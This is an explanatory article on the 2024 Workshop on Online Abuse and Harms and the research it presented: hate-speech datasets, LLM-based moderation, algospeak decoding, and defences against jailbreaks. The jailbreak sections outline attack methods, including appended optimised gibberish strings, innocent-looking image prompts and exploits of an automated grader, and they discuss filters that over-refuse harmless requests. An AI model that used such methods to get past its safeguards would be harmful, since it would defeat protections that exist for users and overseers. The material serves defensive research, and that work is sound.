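# WOAH 2024: The Eighth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms

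## What was WOAH 2024, who organised it and who spoke?

The Eighth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, or WOAH 2024, was a one-day research meeting on hate speech, harassment and other harmful material online, and on software for finding and responding to it. It took place in Mexico City on 20 June 2024 alongside NAACL, one of the large conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Such a workshop is a small conference inside a bigger one, with its own call for papers, peer review and published proceedings.

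The theme that year was online harms in the age of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that can write, answer and classify on instruction, and by mid-2024 millions of people could easily use one. The organisers wanted papers on how malicious users can have LLMs write abuse in bulk and how platforms can use the same models to read and judge posts.

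### How software judges a post

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, hides, labels or leaves up. People cannot read every post, so platforms rely on classifiers, programs that assign each text a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". To make one, researchers usually start with a large sample of posts that annotators have labelled by hand. They then fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on those posts. The classifier does one task, and it tends to need new labels when the task, the language or the slang changes.

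Prompting requires no extra training. The researcher gives the model an instruction ("Is this post hateful? Answer yes or no") along with the post, and records its answer. This is called zero-shot prompting when the instruction contains no solved examples. It is appealing for languages with little labelled data. In *Respectful or Toxic?*, presented at the 2023 workshop, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) tested zero-shot prompting on eight benchmark datasets. They found that recent LLMs could match or beat fine-tuned models, though the choice of prompt and model made a large difference.

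Comparing classifiers takes a score, and plain accuracy is a poor one because abuse is rare. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful. A program that never flags anything is right 95% of the time and useless. Now take a classifier that flags 60 posts, of which 40 really are hateful:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful: 40/60, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught: 40/50, or 0.80.
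- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so flagging every post does not produce a high F1. A program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.05 and its F1 about 0.10.

Low precision and low recall harm different people. Battistelli, Benamara and Patti (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue of the TAL Journal on Abusive Language*, call treating harmless speech as hateful over-moderation and missing hateful speech under-moderation. Over-moderation can harm the groups that moderation should protect, for instance when a system flags an old slur that members of a group use among themselves as a sign of belonging. F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit every platform.

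F1 scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Some researchers compute the score for the hateful class alone, while others average it over all classes (macro F1). In the example above, the "not hateful" class has an F1 of 0.98, so the classifier that scored 0.73 on the hateful class has a macro F1 of 0.86. Scores also depend on the number of labels. In *EkoHate*, Ilevbare, Alabi, Adelani and colleagues (2024) report F1 scores on tweets about a Nigerian election of 95.1 out of 100 with two labels and 70.3 with four.

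### From abusive language to online harms

The series began in Vancouver on 4 August 2017 as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online. Its proceedings, *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (2017), record 21 submissions and 14 accepted papers. The organisers gave each paper three reviewers from NLP and at least one from outside it. Both invited speakers had personal experience of online abuse. Carol Todd had founded an awareness organisation after the suicide of her daughter Amanda, and hate groups had targeted Brianna Wu, a games developer.

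According to dblp's bibliography page, *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, the second edition met in Brussels in 2018 and the third in Florence in 2019. The workshop had its present name by the fourth edition, which ran online in 2020. That edition's theme was social bias in detection systems, and its call, WOAH's *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2020), invited civil society groups to send reports, case studies and accounts of lived experience. Submissions later held fairly steady, with 47 in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, according to Battistelli and colleagues.

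The workshop grew after 2024. The ninth edition, held in Vienna on 1 August 2025, accepted 38 of 72 archival submissions and 11 of 15 non-archival ones. Its theme was "Harms Beyond Hate Speech", and the introduction to *The 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2025) lists child sexual abuse material, radicalisation and misinformation among the subjects this was meant to include. The tenth edition was scheduled for 29 October 2026 at EMNLP, another NLP conference, with a theme that looked back over ten years, according to the call for papers (WOAH, 2026). *Join Us in Organising the 11th Edition of the WOAH Workshop!* (Calabrese, 2026), a message sent in August to recruit organisers for the following year, gives the venue as Budapest.

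### What the organisers asked for

The 2024 call for papers, WOAH's *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms 2024* (2024), sets out a theme with two parts. The first is how to stop LLMs from following malicious instructions and generating toxic content. The organisers reasoned that a model without safeguards will readily comply with such instructions, and that bad actors can exploit even the safest models. The second is how to use LLMs to improve content moderation and support countermeasures such as personalised counterspeech, which means challenging a hateful post with a reply tailored to the case instead of deleting the post.

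Stopping a model from writing abuse and using a model to moderate it are rather different research problems. In the first, the model needs protecting, and success means that attacks on it fail. The second raises older questions in the field, such as who supplied the labels and how many errors of each kind are tolerable. The theme was an addition to the workshop's standing topics, which included new datasets, bias in existing detectors and the legal side of moderation, so a paper did not have to involve LLMs to be accepted.

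Authors could submit three kinds of work. Academic papers ran to eight pages, or four for a short paper, and accepted ones were archival, meaning they appeared in the published proceedings. Non-archival submissions were summaries of up to two pages, for work in progress or work already published elsewhere. Civil society reports, from groups such as charities and campaigners, were also non-archival, but they had no upper page limit and were the only submissions that did not have to be anonymous. The organisers described the two non-archival forms as a way to create a meeting place for academics and civil society. No entry in the 2024 programme is labelled as a civil society report, though the 2025 programme labels one, on monitoring hate speech in Indonesia.

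The organisers received 56 submissions and accepted 33, about 59%. The proceedings contain 24 archival papers. The programme also lists posters of papers that NAACL accepted, so its entries do not add up to 33.

### Organisers, speakers and the day

Seven people signed the introduction to the proceedings, *The 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2024). Three were at Bocconi University in Milan: Paul Röttger, Debora Nozza and Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco. The others were Yi-Ling Chung of the Alan Turing Institute, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani of Google Research, Zeerak Talat of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Agostina Calabrese of the University of Edinburgh. The front matter lists Calabrese among the programme chairs but not on the organisers' page, and gives Röttger's affiliation as Bocconi on one page and Oxford on another. More than 120 reviewers served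 under them. Röttger was also an author of two of the archival papers, and Talat of one.

| Time | Item |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Opening remarks |
| 09:15 | Invited talk: Alicia Parrish, Google |
| 09:45 | Invited talk: Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face |
| 10:30 | Invited talk: Apostol Vassilev, NIST |
| 11:00 | Poster session, in person |
| 13:45 | Invited talk: Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cohere |
| 14:15 | Outstanding paper talks |
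| 14:30 | Lightning talks by remote participants |
| 15:15 | Invited talk: Lama Ahmad, OpenAI |
| 16:30 | Panel discussion |
| 17:30 | Closing remarks |

The call had promised speakers from academia, industry and public policy, but none of the five came from a university. The proceedings list four at companies that build or host AI models and the fifth, Vassilev, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This differs sharply from 2017 and looks like a consequence of the theme, since how to make a deployed model refuse requests is a question for the people who deploy it. The Vienna workshop a year later partly reversed the change, with an independent trauma counsellor and a researcher on children's online safety alongside a speaker from Meta.

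The five speakers each had half an hour in Mexico City, but the proceedings contain no titles, abstracts or transcripts of their talks. Only Parrish has related work elsewhere in the programme, as a co-author of *Adversarial Nibbler*, a crowdsourcing procedure for finding harmful output from image generators. That was a separate lightning talk and does not indicate what the keynote covered. The organisers invited all five speakers back for an hour-long closing panel on the theme. The proceedings record the panel only in the timetable.

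The awards are just as poorly documented. The timetable allots fifteen minutes to outstanding paper talks but gives no names. Records for other years are better. UBC Computer Science's *Outstanding Paper Award* (2023) credits the 2023 prize to Laks Lakshmanan, Md Tawkat Islam Khondaker and Muhammad Abdul-Mageed, and the 2025 programme lists two papers, by Dayei Oh and Mark Hill, in its slot for best paper and best theme paper.

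### What the 24 papers were about

The table below roughly groups the abstracts in the *Proceedings of the 8th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2024)* (2024), though several papers could fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Papers | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets and test suites | 8 | Nigerian election tweets; Hausa Facebook comments; Hebrew posts; Ukrainian toxicity; gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English; incel memes; counterspeech strategies; tests for the languages of Singapore |
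| Methods of detection | 8 | Conspiracy theories on German Telegram; training when abuse is rare; classifiers that keep learning; algospeak (altered words that dodge filters); spreaders of unreliable news; synthetic training data; explanations drawn from LLMs; covert toxicity (abuse by implication) |
| Studies of language and behaviour | 5 | Radicalisation; disgust in the Greek parliament; words for LGBT+ people in Mexico; Twitter after Elon Musk's takeover; stigma against the poor |
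| Critiques of concepts and data | 2 | Confusing hate with offence; which countries hate speech datasets represent |
| Protecting an LLM from misuse | 1 | A safety classifier that resists jailbreaks |

The last row holds a single paper, *Adversarial Prompt Shield*, about a filter for prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers. The paper on Ukrainian comes closest to joining it, since its abstract gives the development of safe language models as one motive, but it contributes labelled data and classifiers for toxic text. Eight of the other abstracts mention an LLM as a tool for tasks such as labelling posts, decoding slang, translating test cases or sorting counterspeech. The archival papers therefore covered the theme's interest in using LLMs more than its interest in making them safe. The non-archival programme reduced this imbalance a little with *Adversarial Nibbler* and a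 study in which Rajiv Movva, Pang Wei Koh and Emma Pierson compared LLM and human ratings of how safe a conversation is.

That balance is perhaps unsurprising, because the workshop's regular authors already had datasets and classifiers and could use an LLM as a better or cheaper component in that work. Defending the LLM itself requires other skills. In its 2026 call for papers, WOAH criticised the decade's research more broadly for often putting detection ahead of intervention and favouring languages with plenty of data. The first criticism fits 2024 well, but the second fits less well because many of that year's datasets were for languages with little labelled material.

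Several papers had little to do with LLMs or with moderation itself. Lislevand, Pavlopoulos, Louridas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Emotion of Disgust in Greek Parliament Records*, trained a classifier to detect disgust, ran it over speeches from 1989 to 2020 and ranked the parties by the result. They also found two words that speakers used in increasingly negative emotional contexts. *The Mexican Gayze*, by Andersen, Ojeda-Trueba, Vásquez and colleagues (2024), followed nouns for LGBT+ people through ten years of Mexican tweets. Most of the terms had shifted in meaning or connotation, but the authors found no general pattern beyond that. All four authors had worked on an anti-LGBT+ tweet corpus that appeared at the 2023 workshop.

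Work on aporophobia, or prejudice against the poor, also continued from 2023. Kiritchenko, Curto Rex, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Aporophobia* that existing datasets and models could not deal with it. In *A Bayesian Quantification of Aporophobia*, Brate, van Erp and van den Bosch (2024) used Reddit comments to estimate how strongly stigmatising topics are associated with talk of low wealth, and whether that context worsens the stigma attached to Black people.

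Two of the detection papers tried to get more out of limited data. *Harnessing Personalization Methods* (Ashraf, Gruschka, Flek and colleagues, 2024) added information about each user's writing to the classification of unreliable news and improved substantially on earlier systems. *Improving aggressiveness detection* (Reyes-Ramírez, Aragón, Sánchez-Vega and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic training examples from a diffusion language model, which builds text by gradually removing noise, and reported a slight improvement.

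In *Investigating radicalisation indicators in online extremist communities*, De Kock and Hovy (2024) measured how hostile users of two extremist communities were, how long they stayed and how connected they became. Their models used a user's first few interactions to predict the highest level the user would reach on each measure, and they concluded that such methods are effective at identifying people at risk. Such a tool raises a worry about acting on forecasts of what someone may become. *Pathways to Radicalisation* (2025), a position paper De Kock wrote with Talat, Schlichtkrull and Madhyastha, still recommends machine learning for studying radicalisation but warns researchers against the temptation to focus on prediction.

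## How were language models to be kept from producing harmful content?

Developers can make a language model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests or by putting a filter around it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past the training, so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024), the only archival paper at WOAH 2024 about protecting a model, presents a filter called a safety classifier. This small separate model labels each prompt safe or unsafe and stops the unsafe ones before they reach the LLM.

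Such a filter takes little compute to run, and its owner can update it without retraining the LLM. But it is also a language model, so an attack that works on the LLM may also work on the filter. Kim and colleagues found that existing filters had this weakness and designed their own, Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS), to avoid it.

### How Adversarial Prompt Shield works

APS is built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of an older language model called BERT. It has 66 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the LLMs it guarded in the tests had about seven billion. The main alternative, Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) classifier, has 311 million.

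The classifier reads the last eight turns of a conversation, including the message it is judging, because a message can look harmless without its context. Two extra layers on top of DistilBERT turn the text into a single number, which decides the label. Average F1 was 72.7 with four turns, 73.4 with six and 73.9 with eight, so the extra context helped only a little. The eight-turn window was chosen using the test sets, which may make the final scores slightly too high.

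The training data is the more original part. Kim and colleagues were worried about an attack that adds an automatically optimised string, which looks like gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. Producing each string took them 61 to 102 seconds on average, depending on the LLM, which is slow if a training set needs many thousands. They reasoned that a classifier might not need real attack strings if it could learn to tell a request from the noise after it. So they appended meaningless text to existing labelled texts, and called the resulting datasets Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue (BAND).

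APS has two versions. APS Random was trained on texts with twenty random words and symbols appended, which takes under a tenth of a second. APS Pseudo used a rough imitation of the optimised strings, which takes about two seconds per string, but only for AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The other training texts got random additions. These texts included Wikipedia comments, conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and Anthropic's records of testers trying to get harmful answers from its models.

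### What the tests found

Kim and colleagues tested the filters in two ways. In the first, they measured F1 on unsafe texts, with and without random text at the end. In the second, they put each filter in front of three open LLMs and measured the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that end in a harmful answer. An attack counted only if it got past both the filter and the LLM's own training. They used another classifier to judge the answers.

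| Filter | Average F1, original texts | Average F1, random text added | Attack success on Vicuna | On Falcon | On Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| BAD | 70.5 | 47.2 | 22.8% | 41.0% | 32.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 51.0 | 50.8 | 22.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| APS without BAND | 73.9 | 60.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| APS Random | 73.5 | 73.4 | 1.9% | 1.28% | 1.3% |
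| APS Pseudo | 73.4 | 73.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*The attack success columns are for the optimised attack.*

The older filter did much worse on some texts than the averages suggest. AdvBench contains only unsafe prompts, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 1. F1 is then 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so R = F1/(2 − F1). BAD scored 73.5 on the original AdvBench prompts, which means it caught 0.735/1.265, or 58% of them. Adding random text to the end of the prompts, without any optimisation, lowered its score to 3.8, which means it caught only 0.038/1.962, or about 2%.

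The fourth row of the table shows that APS did not get its robustness from the small base model, since APS without BAND also lost much of its accuracy. On one corpus of messages that people had written to evade a classifier, its F1 fell from 82.2 to 18.8 when random text followed the message. The F1 of APS Random fell only from 76.5 to 75.6.

In the abstract, Kim and colleagues say that their classifier can reduce attack success "by up to 44.9%". This figure comes from the Falcon result for APS Pseudo, where attack success fell from 44.9% to zero. The reduction is therefore 44.9 percentage points, or 100% in relative terms.

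### How far to trust the result

A filter that blocked every prompt would also reduce attack success to zero. The F1 scores partly rule out this explanation, because most of the corpora mix safe and unsafe texts. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments are unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, blocking everything would score an F1 of about 18 there, and APS Random scored 65.7. The Anthropic corpus provides much weaker evidence. About 58% of its conversations are unsafe, so blocking everything would score about 73, not far below the 79.8 of APS Random.

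Kim and colleagues do not report how many harmless prompts APS blocks, which is the number an operator would most want. A rough guess is possible for the Wikipedia comments. If precision and recall were both 0.66 and 100 of 1,000 comments were unsafe, the filter would wrongly flag 34 of the 900 harmless ones, or nearly 4%. At that rate, a chatbot with millions of users would refuse a lot of harmless prompts.

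A more serious problem is that AdvBench, which supplied the prompts for every attack test, is also listed among the training corpora, and the paper does not describe how it was divided between training and testing. The published percentages fit a test set of 312 prompts, 60% of the collection (140 successes out of 312 is 44.9%, and 4 is 1.28%), so the test prompts may well have been kept out of training. Even then, the classifier had trained on requests from the same source as the test prompts.

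*Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023), an earlier version of the work, suggests how much this matters, because it used AdvBench only for testing. The best of its three noise-trained filters cut attack success on Falcon from 88.7% to 28.0%, and the weakest cut it to 43.8%. Across the three LLMs, the filters stopped roughly a third to two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which was a real improvement on BAD but far from stopping nearly all of them.

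The two sets of attack rates are not directly comparable, because the 2023 version counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. A manual check of 100 of Vicuna's answers changed about 27% of the labels. However, the 2024 filters also have higher F1 scores, which do not depend on that measure. Both scored 100 on plain AdvBench prompts, while the best 2023 filter scored 79.6, which means it caught about 66% of them. Training on AdvBench is the obvious explanation for most of that increase. Training on prompts with appended text does seem to teach a classifier to handle such text, but the near-zero attack rates are probably a poor guide to how well it would handle unfamiliar kinds of request.

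The tests were also narrow. In every attack, the noise came at the end of the prompt, as it did in the training data, and the authors suggest placing it elsewhere in future work. The attack strings were optimised only against the LLMs, but a determined attacker would try to beat APS too. Each APS model was trained only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Many jailbreaks are written in readable language, such as requests for the model to play a character. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, compared 18 defences and found that performance varied considerably with the style of jailbreak. A defence's success against one style is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another. On types of attack that were not in the defences' training data, simple baselines were competitive with many of the most advanced defences.

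### When the prompt looks harmless

A filter that checks only prompts can miss harmful requests that look innocent. *Adversarial Nibbler*, one of the workshop's non-archival talks, was about such prompts. The full paper (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. In a typical entry, the prompt described something that looks like blood, such as ketchup or red paint, and the generator produced a gory image.

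The first round ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from five models, DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model made each one. After picking a harmful image, the participant described the trick, the harm and any group it targeted, and rewrote the prompt to say plainly what the image showed. Five professional raters checked each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety.

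Of the 214 people who tried the system, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompt and image. The raters often disagreed with the participants about the prompts and judged nearly half of them unsafe, perhaps because people can guess that a request for a sleeping horse in ketchup is meant to produce an unsafe image. The competition was looking for safe prompts that produced unsafe images, but by the paper's counts, the raters found that combination in only about 31% of the pairs.

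Automatic filters did much worse than the raters at spotting the intent. Quaye and colleagues ran a set of Google's proprietary safety classifiers over the submissions. The text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that the raters judged unsafe, and the image classifiers missed 14% of the unsafe images. Where the raters and the text classifiers agreed that a prompt was safe, 64% of the images were still unsafe. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, since participants submitted only images they thought harmful. But it shows that a prompt filter can work as intended and still let harmful images through, and that checking the output catches much of what checking the prompt misses.

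One enthusiast contributed about 37% of the dataset, so the authors sampled that person's entries to limit the effect on their analysis. Judging by web statistics, over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe and almost none were in Africa. Sexual images were the most common harm. Participants reported 821 of them, and at least three of the five raters agreed on 769. Participants also reported 407 cases of stereotypes and bias, but three or more raters agreed on only 3. The authors attribute this disagreement to differences in background and experience. It makes the dataset far less useful for testing for bias than for sexual images.

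### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Later filters increasingly check answers as well as prompts. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used an LLM to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. As with BAND, much of the training data is text altered with little effort, but the alterations include translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks.

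The researchers offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on serious attempts, and none succeeded. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a public product.

An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the computing required. In automated tests, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were only against the prototype. The researchers also measured each part of the prototype separately on a sample of the attackers' prompts. Checking prompts alone reduced attack success from 14% to 2%, and checking answers too reduced it to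 0.5%.

Anthropic's next design addressed a weakness in this one. Some harmful answers look innocent until one reads the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had a classifier judge the two together. To save money, they then added a cheap first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, this check uses internal activity that the LLM has already computed, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

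| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| With a cheaper first check | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it does in their own table, where the previous generation refused 0.073% and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The big gain is in computing cost. The evidence on security is encouraging but limited, since at the previous generation's rate 198,000 attempts would have turned up only three or four serious weaknesses. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal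 jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

One refusal in 2,000 is still far below 44%, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. But an average over all traffic can hide frequent refusals for a few users. Sharma and colleagues had already found that wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Anthropic explains in a post on Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards that it chose to block almost all biology queries when it released the model in 2026, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic.

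The number of harmless requests a filter blocks therefore depends partly on a decision about risk. In describing its jailbreak framework, Anthropic refers to a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that a filter blocks as a precaution, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wrongful block can also be less disruptive for the user than it once was, because most queries blocked on Fable 5 and 5.1 may instead get an answer from the next most capable model, according to Anthropic's help pages. When the company revised a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, covering AI development, in June, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

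### Who decides that an answer was harmful?

Every attack success rate depends on how the answers are judged, and people rarely read all of them. The judging can be easier to exploit than the safeguards being tested. In the 2025 trial of Anthropic's prototype, an LLM graded answers by how many expected details they contained. The most successful participants mostly exploited this grading, for example with very long answers, instead of defeating the filter.

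A lightning talk at WOAH 2024 examined whether LLMs judge safety as people do. The full paper, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), used 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, each of which 112 annotators had rated safe or unsafe. Five LLMs rated the same conversations, and the paper compared each model's ratings with the average human rating. It used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation.

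GPT-4 reached 0.59 and the median annotator 0.51, so GPT-4 was closer to the group's view than most of its members were. This comparison slightly favours GPT-4, which scored 0.59 when Movva and colleagues asked it to analyse the conversation before rating it, but 0.47 when they asked for a rating alone. The average of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72, so a developer who can afford three annotators per conversation would do better with them than with GPT-4, at least on this dataset.

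GPT-4 also tended to be more lenient than the human annotators about advice and stricter about prejudice. It rated 27 conversations as safe that most annotators thought unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated another 21 as unsafe that most annotators accepted, and 15 of these involved a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. Because the disagreements followed this pattern, averaging more GPT-4 ratings would not remove them.

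Movva and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups of annotators than others. They found no significant differences by race and gender, but the dataset was too small to rule them out. Although GPT-4 could approximate the average opinion, it failed to predict which conversations one racial group would find more unsafe than another.

Later studies of LLM judges found similar limits. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), the judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, and less than 60% of the time on self-harm. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), researchers compared the combined verdict of six open models with one trained annotator's labels on 2,123 conversations with AI companions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.59, usually considered moderate. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the models' verdicts, so the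 final labels are not an independent check on those models.

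## What did the papers find about moderating what people post?

To avoid automatic filters, some TikTok users write "le dollar bean" for "lesbian" and "panini" for "pandemic". A classifier trained on ordinary words may miss these substitutions, which are known as algospeak. *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could turn such terms back into plain language, which an existing classifier could then classify.

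The terms came from an earlier study, whose authors collected 70 of them in 2022 and checked them in interviews with 19 TikTok creators. Fillies and Paschke dropped one because its meaning was unclear. They left an emoji out of the score because GPT-4 did not display its answer. They sorted the terms into seven classes and wrote a prompt for each class.

| Class | Example | Terms scored | Decoded without context |
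|---|---|---|---|
| Altered into a non-word | "str8" (straight) | 17 | 17 |
| Altered into another real word | "corn" (porn) | 5 | 3 |
| Abbreviation | "ED" (eating disorder) | 5 | 5 |
| Emoji | a symbol standing for Ukraine | 20 | 12 |
| Paraphrase | "clock app" (TikTok) | 3 | 3 |
| Existing word with a new meaning | "panini" (pandemic) | 7 | 5 |
| Similar sound | "le dollar bean" (lesbian) | 11 | 9 |

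GPT-4 decoded 54 of the 68 terms (79.4%). When Fillies and Paschke gave it an example sentence for each of the other 14, it decoded 13 more, bringing the total to 67 (98.5%).

Both figures overstate how well the method would work on a platform. Fillies and Paschke named the kind of alteration in each prompt, so for "not see" (Nazi) they told GPT-4 to consider words that sound alike. A platform would not know the kind of alteration or which words in a post were algospeak. They also revised the prompts on these same terms until GPT-4 got more than half of each class right, and they kept no fresh terms for a final test.

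GPT-4 was never given the other 54 terms in a sentence and might have got some of them wrong, so the 98.5% is not its accuracy with context either. The sentences could also be very helpful, such as the one for "cornucopia" (which stands for homophobia), which described a statement towards gay people.

A moderator would also need to know how often GPT-4 wrongly finds a hidden meaning. The test included no ordinary uses of listed terms such as "corn", "accountant" and "swimmers", so its results don't establish whether GPT-4 would misread a recipe for corn. A post can also be harmless even if GPT-4 decodes it correctly. Many of the terms refer to subjects such as autism, COVID-19 or being gay, and Fillies and Paschke point out that people use algospeak for legitimate purposes such as sex education. A platform that ran the decoded words through a crude filter could remove those posts.

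The terms had also been in the news before the test, so GPT-4 may have learned some of them in training. Fillies and Paschke suspect it would do worse on newer terms.

### Conspiracy theories on Telegram

Researchers often collect posts about conspiracy theories by searching for particular phrases. A classifier trained on those posts can score well by recognising the phrases, but miss posts that express the same idea in other words. Pustet, Steffen and Mihaljević (2024), in *Detection of Conspiracy Theories Beyond Keyword Bias in German-Language Telegram*, avoided this by using 3,663 randomly sampled messages from about 100 public channels opposed to pandemic measures. About 36% of the messages contained a conspiracy theory.

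They fine-tuned a German version of BERT after training it further on unlabelled text of the same kind. They compared it with three LLMs that answered yes or no to a prompt. Some prompts included an expert definition of a conspiracy theory, some had meaningless filler text in its place, and some had neither. Others gave 14 solved examples but no definition. On a test set of 345 messages, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.79 on the conspiracy class.

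| Model | With definition | No definition | Filler text | 14 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.75 | not tested | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

*F1 on the conspiracy class. The last column averages ten runs with different examples.*

GPT-4 matched the score of a model trained on about 2,800 labelled messages. But the two disagreed on 15% of the test set, or about 52 messages, so switching from one to the other would change whose posts a platform removes even if the score stayed the same.

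Both models were worse at detecting conspiracy messages that told only part of the story. Pustet and colleagues had labelled whether each message mentioned an actor, a strategy and a goal. GPT-4 detected 88% of the conspiracy messages that mentioned at least two of these and 69% of those that mentioned only one. The fine-tuned model detected 82% and 61%, respectively.

Pustet and colleagues then tried the fine-tuned model on later messages from a wider range of channels. Its F1 score was 0.72 on messages from mid-December 2021 to March 2022 and 0.67 on those from April 2022 to July 2023. They suggest the second sample was harder to classify because it covered a broader range of dates and topics.

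Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for most of the drop from 0.79, which is that conspiracy theories were rarer in the later samples. They made up a third of the original test set but only 11% and 13% of the later samples. When the target is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. On the original test set, the model caught 76% of conspiracy messages and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. With the same error rates, its F1 would have been about 0.63 on the first later sample and 0.66 on the second, slightly below its actual scores.

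The model still seems to work fairly well on later messages, although it missed 30% of the conspiracy messages in the second sample, compared with 18% in the first. The original score of 0.79 was probably higher than the model would achieve in everyday use. In both later samples, 36% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. That may be tolerable for the monitoring groups that Pustet and colleagues had in mind, whose staff can read what the model finds, but it is far too many for automatic removal. Pustet and colleagues also ran the model on 2.36 million messages, and it flagged about 277,000 of them, or nearly 12%. At the same precision, about 100,000 of those flags would be wrong.

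Later studies report higher scores, but on data that probably made the task easier. In *Belief Is All You Need* (2025), a fine-tuned relative of BERT scored 0.85 to 0.87 on a dataset of messages from Singapore-based Telegram groups, half of them conspiratorial. *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026) tested about a dozen LLMs without giving them solved examples, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, reached an F1 of 0.90. That comparison used only 150 labelled posts, and the study gathered its posts by keyword.

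### How much the wording of a prompt matters

When Pustet and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a probability instead of a yes or no on the Telegram data, it oddly did best with the filler text, at 0.76, and worse with the expert definition, at 0.72. That difference may be due to chance, but *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) found similar inconsistency in a much larger experiment, with 362,928 answers from three LLMs on four labelling tasks and up to 16 versions of each prompt.

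In one task, language models labeled 3,480 social media comments as toxic or not. Adding a definition of toxicity to the prompt raised the accuracy of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, from 69% to 73%. It lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 from 83% to 81%, and that of Falcon, a small open model, from 31% to 24%. Asking for a numerical score instead of a label lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by about five percentage points and PaLM 2's by about six, but raised Falcon's.

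The wording of the prompt also affected how much toxicity a model appeared to find. Falcon labelled 78% of the comments toxic when the prompt asked only for an answer and 92% when it also asked for an explanation. The human annotators had labelled 17% toxic. Falcon was clearly unfit for the task, but the experiment shows how a researcher could report a rise in abuse after changing only the prompt. All three models date from 2023, so these effects may not hold for current ones, but trying several prompts before trusting a result is still an easy precaution.

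### Abuse without abusive words

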